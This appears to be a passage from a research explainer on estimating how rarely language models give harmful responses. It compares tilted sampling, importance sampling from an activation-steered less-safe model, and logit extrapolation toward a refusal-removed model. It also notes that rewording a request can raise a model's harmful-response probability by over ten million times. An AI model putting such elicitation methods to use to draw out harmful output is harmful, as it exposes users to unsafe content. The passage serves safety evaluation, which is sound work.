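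Another language model, the judge, classified responses as harmful or harmless. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it will flag at least one of 10,000 harmless responses 63% of the time. Some of the increase could therefore come from the judge's mistakes. The judge's false positive rate also limits how small a probability any of these methods can measure, even if the method samples more efficiently.

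Harmful responses also have no simple acceptance region. Whether a response is harmful depends on hundreds of tokens, each of which changes the activations that follow, so the half-space geometry behind QLD does not apply. The methods that researchers have run on full responses mostly sample text. Three of them hold the prompt fixed and estimate how often random generation produces a rare response. These are Angell and colleagues' method, Dorman and colleagues' method, and Logit Path Extrapolation, which Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri developed in 2026.

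| Method | Models | Ordinary responses used for comparison | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | TinyStories-8M | 4.2 million | Densities orders of magnitude lower, with the same number of tokens |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 | 10,000 per request | 10 to 20 times fewer responses |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Qwen 3 4B | 100,000 per request | Up to 30 times fewer responses |

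These gains are not comparable with Wu and Hilton's results, where only the prompt was random. They are also hard to compare with each other, because they measure different kinds of success.

### Sampling from a tilted distribution

Dorman and colleagues studied a model with about 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They gave it the start of a story about a rhinoceros and asked how often its 100-token continuation would be very hard to read. To make such texts common, they sampled from the tilted distribution

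P_λ(x) ∝ P(x) exp(−λφ(x)),

where P(x) is the model's own probability of continuation x and φ(x) is its readability score, roughly the school grade needed to understand it. A negative λ favours difficult texts. With λ = −1, a text that scores ten grades higher than another gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

The algorithm moves from one text to the next in three steps:

1. Cut the current continuation at a random place.
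2. Let the original model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new text with probability min(1, exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old))), or else keep the old one.

The researchers raised the strength of the tilt in ten stages and ran separate chains for easy and difficult texts. They then combined all the samples and reweighted them to recover the original distribution. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. It also requires no access to the weights, because the original model generates every text. The measured distributions were strongly non-Gaussian, so a Gaussian fitted to ordinary texts would probably have estimated the tails poorly.

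The main source of error is that the chains move slowly. Under a strong tilt, they often got stuck on repetitive text, such as a name that repeats the syllable "ru" dozens of times. Doubling the number of steps still changed some tail estimates substantially, though the researchers judge that those estimates have the right order of magnitude.

The method also needs a score that changes gradually, because a judge's yes-or-no output can't guide the chain towards harmful text. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a related score instead, such as the number of suspicious words, but they did not test this on harmful responses.

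### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell and colleagues can use a yes/no judge because they sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often. They make the copy by shifting the model's internal activations, without retraining. The importance weight of a harmful response is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one.

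Long responses make these weights unstable because each token contributes a factor. If every token is 5% more likely under the modified model, a 200-token response has a weight of only about 1/17,000. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by mixing the two models' probabilities for each next token, or by letting the modified model write only the opening and the original model write the rest. Every token the original model writes has a factor of exactly 1. They choose how strongly to apply these methods using 10% of the requests, then use the same settings for all of them.

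With 500 responses, the method could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴, for which ordinary sampling would produce an average of 0.05 hits. It also worked for two kinds of failure on harmless prompts, namely flattering agreement with the user and invented facts. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer failures.

The comparison provides little evidence about probabilities far below 10⁻⁴, because the reference used 10,000 responses per request and left out requests with no hits. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of at least one hit, and if it gets one, its reference value is at least ten times too high. The method doesn't extrapolate from an assumed shape, but like other importance samplers, it can miss kinds of harmful response that the modified model rarely produces.

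### Extrapolating between two models

Logit Path Extrapolation also uses a less safe version of the model, in this case one with its tendency to refuse requests removed. It blends the two models' logits for every next token:

blended logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × less safe logits.

The blend is the original model at α = 1 and the less safe one at α = 0. The method lowers α from 0.95 in steps of 0.05, sampling ten responses at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request. It then raises α back towards 1, sampling up to 100 responses per step, and stops when none comply. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to α = 1.

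For example, if 10% of responses comply at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, the line reaches 10⁻⁵ at α = 1. Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If two of 100 responses at α = 0.7 happen to comply instead of one, the estimate is 16 times higher. Fitting the line to more points reduces this noise.

There is some reason to expect a straight line, because in a choice between two tokens, such as one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer, the log odds are exactly linear in α. The log probability of the rarer token is therefore nearly linear too. A response involves many such choices, so the straight line for complete responses is only an empirical pattern and may not hold for other models.

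The extrapolation can also miss a kind of failure. Suppose the original model complies in English once in a million responses and in French once in 100,000, but the less safe model nearly always answers in English. The line would mostly reflect the English responses and could give an estimate of about one in a million, which is one eleventh of the true rate.

The reported saving is for ranking requests, and does not show that the estimated probabilities are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the model never complied with in 100 responses, and tested how well each method identified the ones that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 responses. The ranking would be the same if every estimate were a thousand times too low. Their method also beat importance sampling, but they drew the importance samples directly from the less safe model, without the mixing and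 switching that Angell and colleagues use to stabilise the weights.

### From one prompt to many

A developer needs to know the probability of a harmful response across all the prompts that users write. This is the average of p(c), the probability of a harmful response to prompt c, over those prompts. A few prompts can dominate this average. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about demeaning someone, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was 5.0 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording. If users chose among all 26 wordings equally often, the average would be at least 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than ten million times the estimate for the original wording.

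An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a very poor guide to deployment. Extreme value forecasts can extend estimates from tested prompts to untested ones, but they assume that the tested prompts are representative. Angell and colleagues suggest building a model of users that generates ordinary prompts, and simulating the user's replies in longer conversations, but they have not yet tested either idea. They used requests that were likely to cause failures because most values of p(c) for ordinary prompts would probably be too small to check by direct sampling.
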